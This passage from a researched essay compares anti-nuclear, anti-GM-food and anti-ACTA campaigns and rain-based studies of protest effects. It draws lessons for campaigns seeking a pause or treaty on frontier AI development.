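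Wyhl remained a regional matter, and the large parties kept nuclear power out of the 1976 election campaign. They could no longer avoid the issue after the authorities licensed a reactor at Brokdorf, in the north, and had equipment moved in overnight behind police lines. Two weeks later, 10,000 people marched on the site and large groups fought the police, according to Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*. Branches of both governing parties then turned against nuclear power. In 1977 courts suspended work at four sites, and the government made new licences depend on a practical plan for the waste. It issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982.

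Americans copied the occupation at Wyhl. In the spring of 1977 about 2,000 members of the Clamshell Alliance, a coalition committed to nonviolence, occupied the site of the planned Seabrook reactors in New Hampshire, and police arrested 1,414 of them. The arrests drew national attention but didn't stop construction. The company finished one reactor and cancelled the other. In the 1980s the governor of Massachusetts delayed the finished reactor by refusing to take part in evacuation planning, and its main owner went bankrupt before the reactor began commercial operation in 1990.

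On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partly melted down. In May at least 65,000 people marched in Washington, and in September about 200,000 rallied in New York. The sociologist Edward Walsh studied the communities around the plant and found that protest increased strongly after the accident. He called such an event a "suddenly imposed grievance", because it gives people a new reason to organise. As Koopmans and Duyvendak note in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Walsh also recognised that existing local organisation mattered.

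Koopmans and Duyvendak used the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 to test how much an accident by itself increases protest. They counted protests from newspaper reports in four countries that the fallout had reached. Protest surged in West Germany and rose more modestly in Switzerland. France had only a few more protests and no significant rise in participation, and there was no change in the Netherlands. West German opponents of nuclear power were already campaigning against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and 80,000 of them had demonstrated less than a month before the accident. The Dutch government, facing an election, quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, which left opponents with little to protest against.

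### Kitschelt's comparison of four countries

Opponents of nuclear power got very different results in four democracies, although they and the technology they opposed were similar in each. *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, by the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt (1986), attributes the difference to two features of the countries' political systems. The first is how open the system is to new demands. An open system has parties that compete to take up new causes, a legislature that can act independently of the government, and officials who consult outsiders. The second is the state's capacity to carry out its decisions, which is high when power is centralised, the government has a strong hold over industry, and courts seldom interfere.

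| | High capacity to carry out policy | Low capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to outsiders** | **Sweden:** opponents worked through parties and a 1980 referendum; parliament set a date for closing all reactors | **United States:** opponents used hearings, lawsuits and local votes; reactors came late and over budget, with no national decision to stop |
| **Closed to outsiders** | **France:** opponents turned to confrontation; the government built its reactors anyway | **West Germany:** opponents occupied sites and went to court; building stalled and a Green party emerged |

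Openness affects how people protest. Opponents tend to lobby and vote where parties and officials listen, and to protest at the building site where they don't. Capacity affects the outcome. A state with high capacity can adopt a new policy and make it work, or ignore the protesters and keep building. A state with low capacity may be unable to do either, so its programme slows down without anyone deciding to end it. Kitschelt, in *Institucionalni pogoji za inovacije na področju energetske politike*, a translated chapter of his 1983 book, adds that groups excluded from making a policy will try to block it when officials carry it out.

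Lawsuits followed the same pattern. Boyle's *Political Frames and Legal Activity* found considerable anti-nuclear litigation in the United States, West Germany and France. West German law required reactors to be as safe as science and technology allowed, so judges could consider whether a reactor met that standard. French judges could consider little beyond irregularities in the paperwork, and dismissed many cases. Even in the United States and West Germany, lawsuits did their damage by causing delays. Kitschelt found that no appeals court in either country had permanently cancelled a reactor's licence by 1986.

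Other scholars sort the countries differently. Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, treats West Germany as fairly open because its federal states and strong courts gave opponents many places to intervene. Kitschelt counted those features as a lack of capacity. Kriesi's version leads to the simpler prediction that a weak state, in which power is divided, lets protesters block policies but is bad at delivering new ones, even those it has promised them.

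Kolb tested the openness theory on 18 countries, using outcomes from before Chernobyl. The measure of success was the number of reactors that opponents had prevented or shut down, divided by the number originally intended. Openness predicted this ratio only after Kolb removed Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where protesters had stopped nuclear power before it began. All four had rather closed political systems but had spent little on reactors, so their governments could back down cheaply. In 1976 the Danish prime minister saw polls showing strong opposition and said that nuclear power could come only with broad public support.

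Conflict among politicians predicted success more strongly than anything else Kolb measured, apart from the advantage movements had in the four countries that had not yet built reactors. The size and intensity of the movement did not predict success. In France, 40,000 to 60,000 people marched against a reactor at Malville in July 1977, but the main parties kept supporting nuclear power, and the movement lost much of its credibility because of the violence that day. A fairly modest Dutch movement, with allies inside the government, got plans for three reactors withdrawn. These are correlations among a handful of countries, and the factors overlap. Protest may also have caused some of the splits among politicians, in which case the figures understate the movements' effect.

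### Was it protest or cost?

Reactors became much more expensive in the 1970s, and after the 1973 oil crisis electricity demand grew more slowly than planners had expected. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and new orders had fallen to a handful a year well before the accident at Three Mile Island. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) argues, contrary to the usual account, that changes in financial and energy markets threatened the industry first, and that the efforts of politicians and companies to defend it gave protesters a visible target.

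Kolb replies that protest was one of the reasons costs rose. New safety rules, which lawsuits and campaigns had encouraged, doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed for each unit of capacity. One German study estimated that a kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs instead of 14.7 without the delays from court orders and changing safety requirements. Delay also gave utilities time to discover that they had overestimated demand. However, regulators would have tightened some of the rules without any protest, so the movement cannot have caused the whole cost difference.

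Koopmans and Duyvendak compare the share of electricity that governments planned in 1974 to get from nuclear power with the share they actually got in 1988. The last two columns give the percentage of people who thought the risks unacceptable minus the percentage who thought nuclear power worthwhile.

| Country | Planned share | Share in 1988 | Net opposition, 1978 | Net opposition, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
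| Belgium | 50% | 66% | +12 | +6 |
| France | 68% | 70% | +2 | −3 |
| Switzerland | 44% | 37% | −2 (1979 vote) | +10 (1990 vote) |
| West Germany | 47% | 34% | +11 | +19 |
| United Kingdom | 43% | 19% | −32 | +1 |
| Netherlands | 43% | 5% | +26 | +27 |
| Italy | 43% | 0% | −24 | +46 |
| Denmark | 23% | 0% | −3 | +49 |

Britain's experience supports the cost explanation. The country built less than half of what it had planned because of problems within the industry, even though its anti-nuclear movement was very weak. France's experience is evidence against the cost explanation, since France carried out its plan in the same years that West Germany's stalled. But France also had a single state-owned utility that kept costs down by building many reactors to a few standard designs. Economics and protest probably reinforced each other, and protest had the most effect where utilities had to pay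 for delays.

Koopmans and Duyvendak also think that people came to accept reactors they could not stop, and turned against them where opponents were winning. The French and Belgian figures fit this. The Italian figures are inconclusive, because the second poll came after Chernobyl and Italians voted against nuclear power in November 1987, before the government finally gave it up.

### Germany after Fukushima

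Germany made its final decision to give up nuclear power in 2011, 36 years after Wyhl. In 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens, who had grown partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, had passed a phase-out law, but Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and within days Merkel ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. About 200,000 people marched in German cities on 26 March, and the next day the Greens won enough votes to lead a state government for the first time. In June parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, after a short delay during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

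After the Fukushima accident, Merkel ordered the first reactor closures before the largest marches, so those marches cannot have caused them. The movement had already provided a party that could take votes from her, a public that distrusted reactors, and a phase-out plan that lawmakers had passed once before. France kept its reactors after the same accident.

### What carries over to AI

By changing her proposal from a unilateral halt to a bilateral one, Forsberg answered the objection that whoever stops will fall behind, which AI companies now raise. The conditional pause and the proposed treaty between Washington and Beijing rest on the same reasoning. But the *Call* could promise to preserve a balance because the two superpowers had roughly equal arsenals. A freeze on AI today would preserve the American lead, so China would have reason to ask for something in return.

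The 1963 test ban suggests that negotiators could forbid only the AI work each side can detect, such as training runs in the largest data centres, and leave out what it can't, such as research into better training methods. Such a partial agreement would be much easier to reach than a full pause, but it could fail as the test ban did, by moving the work somewhere less visible and persuading the public that the danger had passed. The INF Treaty went further and let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy its missiles. Inspectors couldn't confirm the destruction of an AI model in the same way, because a company can copy the model's files and governments cannot count the copies.

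Opponents of data centres are closer to the opponents of reactors. They too can use local permits, courts and votes, and the American political system gives them many chances to block projects. Kriesi's argument implies that these vetoes will be easier to win than a new federal agency or a treaty, which needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. But delay may hurt AI companies less than it hurt utilities. Reactors took many years to build while interest accumulated on the loans, and demand for electricity slowed, so many utilities no longer needed the plants. Data centres take much less time to build, and demand for AI is still growing.

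Kolb's results give campaigners some encouragement. Governments found it easier to give up reactors that nobody had built, and superintelligence does not exist yet. Senior people in the AI industry also openly disagree about the danger. But the companies have already spent heavily on the chips and buildings they would need to build superintelligence, and in that respect they are more like the French state of 1977 than the Danish one.

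Movements against nuclear power could win in one country at a time. A halt to frontier AI, like a halt to the arms race, needs the agreement of a government that foreign protesters cannot vote out. A Soviet leader was eventually willing to meet Western disarmament campaigners and take up some of their ideas, but they had no part in bringing him to power. AI campaigners in London or San Francisco likewise have no say in who leads China.

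## How did protests over genetically modified food and internet law win quickly?

It took opponents of nuclear power in West Germany 36 years to get from the occupation at Wyhl to the vote to close every reactor. Two European campaigns beat governments and large companies much faster. Opponents of genetically modified (GM) food got the European Union (EU) to stop approving new GM crops within about three years of the first shipments. In 2012, opponents of a treaty against counterfeiting and online piracy defeated it five months after most EU governments signed it.

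### How Europeans turned against GM food

Scientists make a GM crop by changing a plant's genes directly, often by adding a gene from another species. The first GM crops to sell widely, many of them from the American company Monsanto, survived a weedkiller or produced their own insecticide. These traits helped farmers but offered shoppers very little.

Shoppers were willing to buy GM food at first. In the summer of 1996, a tomato paste from the British company Zeneca, labelled "genetically altered", outsold all its competitors, according to *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018). Price probably helped. The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets?* describes GM purée selling for about 18% less than the ordinary kind. By the time shops needed to reorder, they faced so much opposition that they dropped the purée.

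In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"). GM crops began arriving in Europe the same month, and the following February Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. BSE and cloning had nothing to do with GM soya, but officials who had been wrong about beef were now vouching for a new food.

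Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from a third to just over half in Britain. In the Netherlands it rose only from 22% to 25%. Researchers disagree about the part the press played. Mohorčich cites George Gaskell's finding that opposition followed the amount of coverage, whether or not it was hostile. Charlie Harrison, who studied the GM protests for lessons about pausing AI, argues in *Go Mobilize?* (2023) that the tone mattered more. Harrison notes that the surge of AI news after ChatGPT's release had not, by then, made the public noticeably more negative about AI.

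Environmentalists had criticised genetic engineering since the 1980s without reaching many people. The British campaign changed its approach in late 1996, according to *Reading Summaries (9)* (2017), a reader's notes on an article by the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro. Large membership groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth called GM products "Frankenfoods", portrayed Monsanto as an arrogant American intruder and pressed shops to stop selling GM food.

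The biotechnology industry made it easier for protesters to win. Schurman and Munro (2010), in *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies*, argue that companies oversold their products because their scientists' excitement was infectious, and that this gave activists more opportunity to act. The Nation's *The Politics of Food* reports that in October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, apologised to Greenpeace for an "enthusiasm" that people could take for arrogance. By then Deutsche Bank was urging investors to get out of agricultural biotechnology.

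The protests against GM crops in the late 1990s were small. Harrison found none that drew tens of thousands of people, so the campaign succeeded without a mass protest. It got into the news through stunts, such as when people dressed as superheroes occupied Monsanto's offices.

Some activists also destroyed crops in test fields. Harrison cites a study of 50 such actions in Britain, 33 of them covert. This suggests that the raiders cared more about making trials expensive than about publicity. One British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 of security. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, and Harrison thinks the raids contributed. But companies also had less reason to test crops once the EU stopped approving them, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the raids caused.

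### Why British supermarkets gave way and American ones did not

Schurman and Munro's book *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010) explains the success of the campaign against genetically modified food largely by the structure of the food trade. Seed companies sell to farmers, who sell to grain traders, who supply food processors, who supply supermarkets. Each business depends on its buyers, so a refusal by supermarkets affects every supplier back to the seed companies. Activists could therefore succeed by persuading supermarkets, without having to persuade Monsanto or farmers.

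The British frozen-food chain Iceland was the first to act, announcing in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand goods. Most of its rivals waited a year. In March 1999 Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer followed, and joined Carrefour of France, Migros of Switzerland and others in a consortium to find non-GM suppliers, according to *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food* (1999) by the British farming news service FWi. Tesco, the biggest British chain, and the food manufacturer Unilever gave way in late April. A month later Friends of the Earth reported that 24 of the 30 largest food producers in Britain had removed GM ingredients or were doing so (FWi, *Most food makers ban GMs*, 1999).

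After two decades of mergers, a few large chains dominated European food retailing and competed hard with one another, often on quality. Schurman and Munro call their position "both very powerful and very vulnerable", because each chain could dictate terms to its suppliers but feared losing shoppers to a rival that advertised itself as GM-free.

Refusing GM ingredients also cost supermarkets very little. Tesco acted after a survey found that one customer in four wanted GM products off the shelves. That minority could decide the matter because hardly any other customers cared about keeping the products. A Tesco director told FWi's *Now Big Guns say No to GM* (1999) that customers saw "no new benefits" in them. Only about 150 of Tesco's 20,000 own-label products contained modified soya or maize, according to The Independent, and ordinary soya and maize were still available.

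The same sort of campaign had a "negligible impact" in the United States, according to *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009). The four largest grocers made over 70% of sales in Britain but 27% in the United States, where campaigners had some 24,600 supermarkets to persuade. American chains also tended to side with food manufacturers against activists, and American shoppers trusted regulators more and cared more about price.

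American activists did win where they could reach a few nervous buyers. Catering and restaurant chains worried about campaigns over GM french fries, and Monsanto abandoned its GM potato. It later gave up GM wheat too, because farmers and food companies feared losing customers at home and abroad, as Messer's review of *Fighting for the Future of Food* explains. These cases support the argument about buyers, but a comparison of two countries can't fully separate the effect of the food trade's structure from that of culture, and Britain had also just been through BSE. American trust in regulators isn't a fixed trait either. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* shows that for decades American health and environmental standards were generally stricter than Europe's.

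### A moratorium without a law

Since 1990 the EU had required a separate approval for every product made with genetic engineering, even if the final product looked harmless. A company applied through one member state, and the others could object or ask for more data, as Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg often did. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth gave these countries scientific papers and put them in touch with sympathetic scientists. An activist told Schurman and Munro that the companies' applications were sketchy and easy to criticise.

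EU approvals of GM products had stalled by the end of 1998. The EU approved its last GM foods that April and its last live GM plants, two varieties of carnation, in October, according to a timeline published by Enviweb. Most supermarkets did not act until spring 1999, so they cannot have caused the initial stall. Harrison concludes that the supermarket campaign strengthened a trend that had begun in 1997, when several governments banned crops that the EU had already approved.

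In June 1999 environment ministers met for 20 hours to revise the rules. France proposed a formal moratorium, and Britain objected that it would be illegal. *EU agrees on tougher GM food control* (Castle, 1999) reported that France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg then announced they would vote against every new application until stricter rules were in force. Eleven applications were waiting for approval, which then needed 62 of the ministers' 87 weighted votes. That meant 26 votes could block an application, and the five countries had 30.

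Jürgen Trittin, Germany's Green environment minister, told The Irish Times that this would be a moratorium in practice, "though legally speaking, we can't call it that". Governments did not need to pass a ban, because a crop stayed off the market unless they approved it.

The stoppage lasted until May 2004, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a GM sweetcorn. It had the power to decide because ministers had failed to agree. By then the EU had tightened its labelling rules. The next year, 22 member states voted down a Commission proposal to lift eight national bans on GM maize and rapeseed (Beran, 2005, *EU ministers uphold sovereign right to ban GMOs*).

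### What the campaign left behind

The restrictions have outlasted the protests by decades. In 2018 European farmers grew less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, mostly insect-resistant maize in Spain, compared with more than 70 million hectares in the United States. In 2010 the EU approved one other crop for growing, the Amflora potato, but its maker withdrew it, and a court annulled the approval in 2013. European farmers still feed their animals imported GM soya, which food labels don't mention.

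The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU denied that there had been a moratorium. According to a WTO summary (2006), the panel found that one had run from June 1999 to August 2003, had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products in dispute and had broken trade rules. It also found that the national bans were not based on proper risk assessments. The ruling did little to change what European farmers grew or what shops sold.

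Critics say this victory harmed people outside Europe. The United States told the panel that the moratorium had led some developing countries to restrict GM trade and research, according to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. Countries that sold food to Europe had good reason to fear losing customers if they planted GM crops. *Europe surrenders in biotech war*, from the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, also accuses European activists of telling African governments that American maize sent as famine relief in 2002 was poison. In response to the trade complaint, the EU said it had a right to assess risks carefully. But Harrison accepts that scientists consider GM food safe and that Europe over-regulated it, which suggests that campaigners can win quickly even when they are wrong about the danger.

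The EU recently loosened its rules for gene-edited plants, which scientists make by precisely altering a plant's existing genes. A court ruled in 2018 that the EU's GM rules covered these plants. Under those rules, approval could take more than ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026).

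In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a regulation that exempts plants from the old rules if their changes are small and could have come from ordinary breeding, though their seed bags must carry a label. The old rules still cover plants with more complex changes and any plant that tolerates a weedkiller or makes a known insecticide, so the traits Monsanto was selling in the 1990s are not exempt. Environmental groups nevertheless call the change backdoor deregulation, according to AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026).

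### ACTA: the treaty that Parliament refused

The campaign against the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) began just after protesters in the United States defeated two bills in Congress, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and its Senate counterpart. The bills would have let courts order American companies to cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. On 18 January 2012 the English-language Wikipedia blacked out its pages for a day in protest, and Google covered its logo with a black bar. Millions of people contacted Congress or signed petitions. The Senate had scheduled a vote for the following week, but its leaders called it off two days after the blackout, and Congress did not revive either bill.

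ACTA was an agreement among the EU, the United States, Japan and eight other countries to enforce copyright and trademarks more strictly. Opponents feared it would push internet providers into policing their customers. When Poland's government confirmed that it would sign, thousands of people demonstrated in Polish cities, many of them young and new to protest. Poland signed anyway on 26 January, along with the EU and 21 other member states. On 3 February Prime Minister Donald Tusk suspended ratification, and on 11 February protesters marched in cities across Europe, including tens of thousands in Germany.

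Negotiators had finished ACTA, but the European Parliament still had to consent. More than two million people signed a petition asking it to refuse, according to Jasserand (2012), in *European Parliament*. The Commission referred the treaty to the EU's highest court and urged members to wait for its opinion, which would have postponed the vote until the protests had died down. Parliament went ahead anyway, and its trade committee voted 19 to 12 to recommend rejection, calling the text too vague, according to The IPKat (2012), a blog on intellectual property law. On 4 July members rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions.

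The ACTA vote was the first time Parliament used its Lisbon Treaty power to reject an international trade agreement, so members were also showing the Commission that it could no longer take them for granted. They gave up very little by refusing. EU officials had tried to reassure opponents by insisting that ACTA would change nothing in European law, according to the Associated Press' *EU Parliament rejects ACTA anti-piracy treaty* (2012), but this also meant that Europe could do without the treaty. After the vote, Parliament's president said that it still supported the fight against piracy. Only Japan ratified ACTA, which never came into force.

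### The copyright directive of 2019

Seven years later, many of the same people fought an EU law that made platforms such as YouTube responsible for copyrighted material their users upload. Opponents expected platforms to protect themselves with automatic filters that would also block jokes, quotations and other lawful uses. About five million people signed a petition, more than had signed against ACTA. On 23 March 2019 about 40,000 people marched in Munich alone. Three days later Parliament passed the law by 348 votes to 274.

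The campaign had come close to winning. In July 2018 Parliament refused to open negotiations on the first version. On the day of the final vote, a motion to allow amendments failed by five votes. Several members then said they had voted the wrong way by mistake, and with their corrections the motion would have passed.

Parliament could only accept or reject ACTA, but it could amend the copyright law. After losing a vote in July 2018, the law's supporters added exemptions, including for small platforms and online encyclopedias, and won the next vote. Musicians, publishers and newspapers also lobbied hard for the law because they expected it to bring them money. In 2012, ACTA's defenders could not point to anyone in Europe who would clearly be worse off without it.

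### Does frontier AI have a chokepoint?

Dockworkers drew their power from a physical bottleneck, while the campaigns over genetically modified food and internet law found a chokepoint in a business or a decision that the product or law could not bypass.

| Target | Who could refuse | Result if nobody acted | Cost of refusing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM ingredients in British shops | A few supermarket chains | Sales continued | Small: ordinary ingredients were available | Withdrawn by 1999 |
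| New GM crops in the EU | Governments with 26 of 87 votes | No approval | Trade disputes with exporters | Blocked until 2004 |
| SOPA | Congress | No new law | Anger from film and music companies | Dropped |
| ACTA | European Parliament | No treaty | Almost none | Rejected |
| Copyright directive | European Parliament | No new law | Lost income for publishers and musicians | Passed |
| Training of a frontier model | In most places, only the developer | Training continues | Lost revenue, and fear of falling behind rivals | Continues |

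The directive passed even though opponents had a vote to target, so a chokepoint is not enough when decision-makers have a lot to lose by refusing. Frontier AI is a harder target because chokepoints are harder to find and decision-makers would lose more by refusing it.

Monsanto's GM soya reached British shoppers through supermarkets such as Tesco, but people use chatbots through the developer's own website or app. The closest equivalents to the supermarkets are the few firms that make advanced chips and the cloud companies that run them. These firms have similar power over developers but would lose more by using it. Tesco could replace GM soya with ordinary soya and sell just as many ready meals, but a chip maker that refused AI developers would lose some of its best customers, and several of the cloud companies build frontier models themselves.

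Harrison also doubts that consumer campaigns could stop AI development, arguing that developers care little about short-term profit, that AI has too many uses to boycott, and that many models are free. The last two reasons still hold, but the first has weakened since 2023 because companies now have far more paying customers to lose.

Votes offer a more promising way to block decisions, but usually to the industry's benefit. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* describes California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the costliest AI models, as fairly light regulation. It passed both houses of the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Blocking a measure leaves the default in place, which was no treaty in the case of ACTA but is more training in the case of AI. Opponents of data centres have the default on their side, which helps explain their success in local politics.

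If a licensing law required companies to get approval before a large training run, officials could delay the run by asking for more evidence, as Austria and Denmark did with GM crops, and campaigners would only have to persuade some of those officials. Such a law would be hard to pass now. The EU adopted its approval system for GM products in 1990, six years before the public took much notice, when companies had few products to defend. AI developers already have a great deal to lose and will fight a licensing law much harder.

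Harrison adds that individual European governments cannot set stricter rules for frontier models than the EU's AI Act, so they cannot use the method that Austria and Denmark used. In the United States, individual states could not easily make up for this, because a company could move its training from California to Texas.

It is more debatable whether AI would be as easy to refuse as GM food. Harrison argues that consumers would lose little from a pause, because they could keep the models they already use. In that respect they would be like Tesco's customers, who never missed GM soya. But governments would face a security risk that GM food did not pose. France could turn away Monsanto's maize without worrying that another country's maize would threaten its security, whereas American and Chinese leaders both fear that a rival could gain a decisive advantage from AI. Harrison accepts that AI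 is the more strategically important technology.

Europe's refusal also did not stop GM crops elsewhere. The area planted worldwide doubled from 39.9 million hectares in 1999 to 81 million in 2004, while the EU was refusing new approvals. Most European opponents could still count the refusal as a success, because they mainly wanted to keep the crops out of their own fields and food. Campaigners who fear superintelligence could not count a regional ban as a success, so many of them want a treaty. But ACTA collapsed after one of its main sponsors refused to ratify it, and Washington or Beijing could block an AI treaty in the same way.

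## Does protest change policy, and how do we know?

People still argue over how much credit protesters deserve for the missile treaty of 1987 and for Europe's cancelled reactors. Case histories can't settle these arguments, because they can't show what would have happened without the protests. Researchers have therefore compared many places or many protests, looking for conditions close to an experiment.

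Simple comparisons between places mislead because people protest most where opinion is already on their side. If 300 people march in one town and none in the next, and the first town then votes ten points more heavily for the marchers' party, that gap may have existed before the march. Comparisons over time have the same problem. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought PauseAI new volunteers and also alarmed politicians, so volunteer numbers and political concern could have risen together even if the volunteers had influenced no one.

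### Using rain as an experiment

Some people who would march on a dry day stay home when it rains, and rain falls on conservative and liberal places alike. Researchers can therefore use rain to study the effects of protest, much as Caprettini and Voth used soil to study the effects of threshing machines, because rain changes the size of a crowd for reasons unrelated to politics.

In an invented example, a hundred counties, each with 100,000 people, plan rallies for the same day, and all are equally likely to get rain.

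| Average per county | Dry counties | Rainy counties | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchers | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Votes for the marchers' party at the next election | 20,000 | 19,500 | 500 |

If the rain affected votes only by shrinking the crowds, each extra marcher was worth five votes:

500 ÷ 100 = 5

That condition, which economists call the *exclusion restriction*, can fail. Reporters might also stay home in the rain, so rainy rallies would get less coverage whatever their size. If the lost coverage by itself reduced the vote by 200, the crowds account for only the other 300 votes, or three per marcher.

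The method also fails if rain barely changes turnout. If rain kept only five marchers away, the same division would give 100 votes per marcher, and a chance difference of two or three marchers would greatly change the answer. Economists would then call rain a *weak instrument*.

### The Tea Party rallies of 2009

The best-known study of this kind is *Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013), which examines the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that opposed the Obama administration's spending and taxes. The movement held its first large national protest on 15 April 2009, the deadline for tax returns, when between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended more than 500 rallies.

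Madestam and colleagues compared 2,758 counties, of which 588 had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day. They allowed for each county's usual chance of rain, its population and its earlier votes. Rain halved attendance, reducing it by 0.082% of the population. At the midterm elections of November 2010, the share of the population voting for Republican House candidates was 1.04 percentage points lower in the rainy counties. In a county of 100,000 people, that means 82 fewer protesters and 1,040 fewer Republican votes:

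1,040 ÷ 82 ≈ 12.7 votes per protester

The margin of error runs from about four votes per protester to about 21. The result also depends on crowd counts, which were as unreliable for the Tea Party as they are for AI marches. Madestam and colleagues averaged three sources. If the highest count for each rally is right, rain kept 0.17% of the population away, and the same calculation gives only about six votes per protester. They estimated 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes nationwide, or about seven per protester.

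Each protester has only one vote, so most of these votes must have come from people who did not attend the rallies. The rallies seem to have worked by building local organisations. Dry counties had about 13% more Tea Party organisers in 2010, and their rallies that year were much larger. In a survey taken shortly before the election, people in dry districts were almost six percentage points more likely to support the movement strongly, compared with an average of 12%. Democratic candidates lost hardly any votes, which suggests that the rallies mainly got conservatives to the polls.

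Madestam and colleagues also studied how House members voted. The American Conservative Union, a lobbying group, scores each member from 0 to 100 on selected bills, 24 of them in 2010. Members from dry districts scored up to four points higher that year, or about one extra conservative vote. This was small compared with the gap of about 85 points between the average Republican and the average Democrat, and many of the bills would have passed anyway. Madestam and colleagues also found that Democrats in dry districts were more likely to retire, but only about 12 of the 256 Democrats retired, too few to support a firm conclusion.

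The effect on members' votes was no smaller in 2010 than in 2009. If members had only taken a big crowd as a sign of what voters wanted, the effect should have shrunk as they got better information, because rain had made some crowds misleadingly small. Madestam and colleagues conclude that protests change politics partly through the organising that follows them.

### How far can we trust the rain?

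Storms cover many counties at once, so neighbouring counties are not independent tests. If a storm covered a region where Republicans were losing ground for other reasons, a researcher could easily mistake the regional trend for an effect of the rain. Gelman (2017), a statistician, put the real sample size closer to five or ten than to 2,758. *Spurious Weather Effects* reports simulations in which standard tests found nonexistent effects up to 99% of the time. *Historical Weather Reveals Bigger Uncertainty in Rainfall's Effect on Turnout* rechecks a well-known analysis of rain and American voting against 73 years of real weather, and warns that the usual methods may understate the uncertainty.

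Madestam and colleagues anticipated this problem and ran a *placebo test*, which checks for an effect where there should be none. They repeated their analysis as if the rallies had taken place on each of 627 April days between 1980 and 2008. On 9% of those days, rain appeared to have a larger effect on the Republican vote share than it did on the real day. The result is therefore suggestive, but it misses the usual 5% standard. When they combined all their outcomes, only 2.9% of the days gave a larger result. The evidence that the rallies did something is therefore stronger than the evidence for their effect on any single outcome.

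Mellon (2025) raises a different objection in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, which reviews 289 studies and lists 194 ways weather could break the exclusion restriction. Mellon calculates that plausible violations are often large enough to overturn published findings. This is most worrying for studies of election-day rain, because rain can directly affect whether people vote. It is harder to see how rain on one Wednesday in April could change an election 18 months later except through the rallies. The most likely other route is news coverage. Newspapers in rainy areas ran about one fewer article each on the Tea Party that week, though this may have been because the rallies were smaller.

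Gelman did not dismiss the study. He thought its explanation, that protests mobilise activists who then do political work, matched what people had long said from qualitative evidence.

### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) studies Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The title refers to how activists with little power can use disruption to get their cause into the news. Their tactics also affect what the news is about. Newspapers wrote about civil rights when police or white mobs attacked peaceful marchers, but they wrote about crime and public order when protesters started the violence.

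Votes followed the same pattern. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5%. To measure the effect of violent protests, Wasow used differences in rainfall in April 1968, when riots broke out after the murder of Martin Luther King. He estimates that the violence shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5–7.9%, which may have been enough to win Richard Nixon that year's close election.

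Wasow's evidence that violent protest did harm is stronger than the evidence that peaceful protest helped. The estimate for peaceful protest compares counties near protests with similar counties elsewhere and doesn't use the weather, and peaceful protesters may have gathered where voters were already moving towards the Democrats. The political scientist Ryan Enos told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the 1960s are hard to compare with recent unrest, because racial tension was near its peak and the riots were far more destructive.

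### Dickens's review for the AI safety community

Michael Dickens, who writes for people deciding which causes to fund, reviewed this research in *Do Protests Work?* (2025). He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US and wanted to find that protests work. The review excluded laboratory experiments and ordinary correlations, leaving five natural experiments.

| Protest | Chance variation | Main result | Main weakness |
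|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Day, 1970 | Rain | Slightly more support for environmental spending years later | Small effect on opinion, clearest among under-20s |
| Riots, 1968 | Rain | Fewer white votes for Democrats | Very different period |
| Tea Party, 2009 | Rain | Republican vote share up about 1.6 points | Neighbouring counties share weather |
| Women's March, 2017 | A mix of weather measures | Vote share of female candidates up about 2.5 points | Rain alone did not predict attendance |
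| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Rain | Democratic vote share up 2.7 points | Failed its placebo test |

Hungerman and Moorthy's Earth Day study found the longest-lasting effects. Rain on 22 April 1970 predicted people's views on the environment in surveys from 1977 to 1993 and rates of birth defects, which pollution can affect, in the 1980s. Rain on other days predicted neither. The evidence on pollution itself was weaker, since only one of the five pollutants examined changed significantly.

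Dickens rejected the Black Lives Matter estimate because rain in the weeks before the protests also seemed to affect the election. The researchers found a statistically significant effect in six of nine placebo periods, where there should have been none. They suggested this was because a wet June often follows a wet spring, but Dickens did not find that explanation convincing enough.

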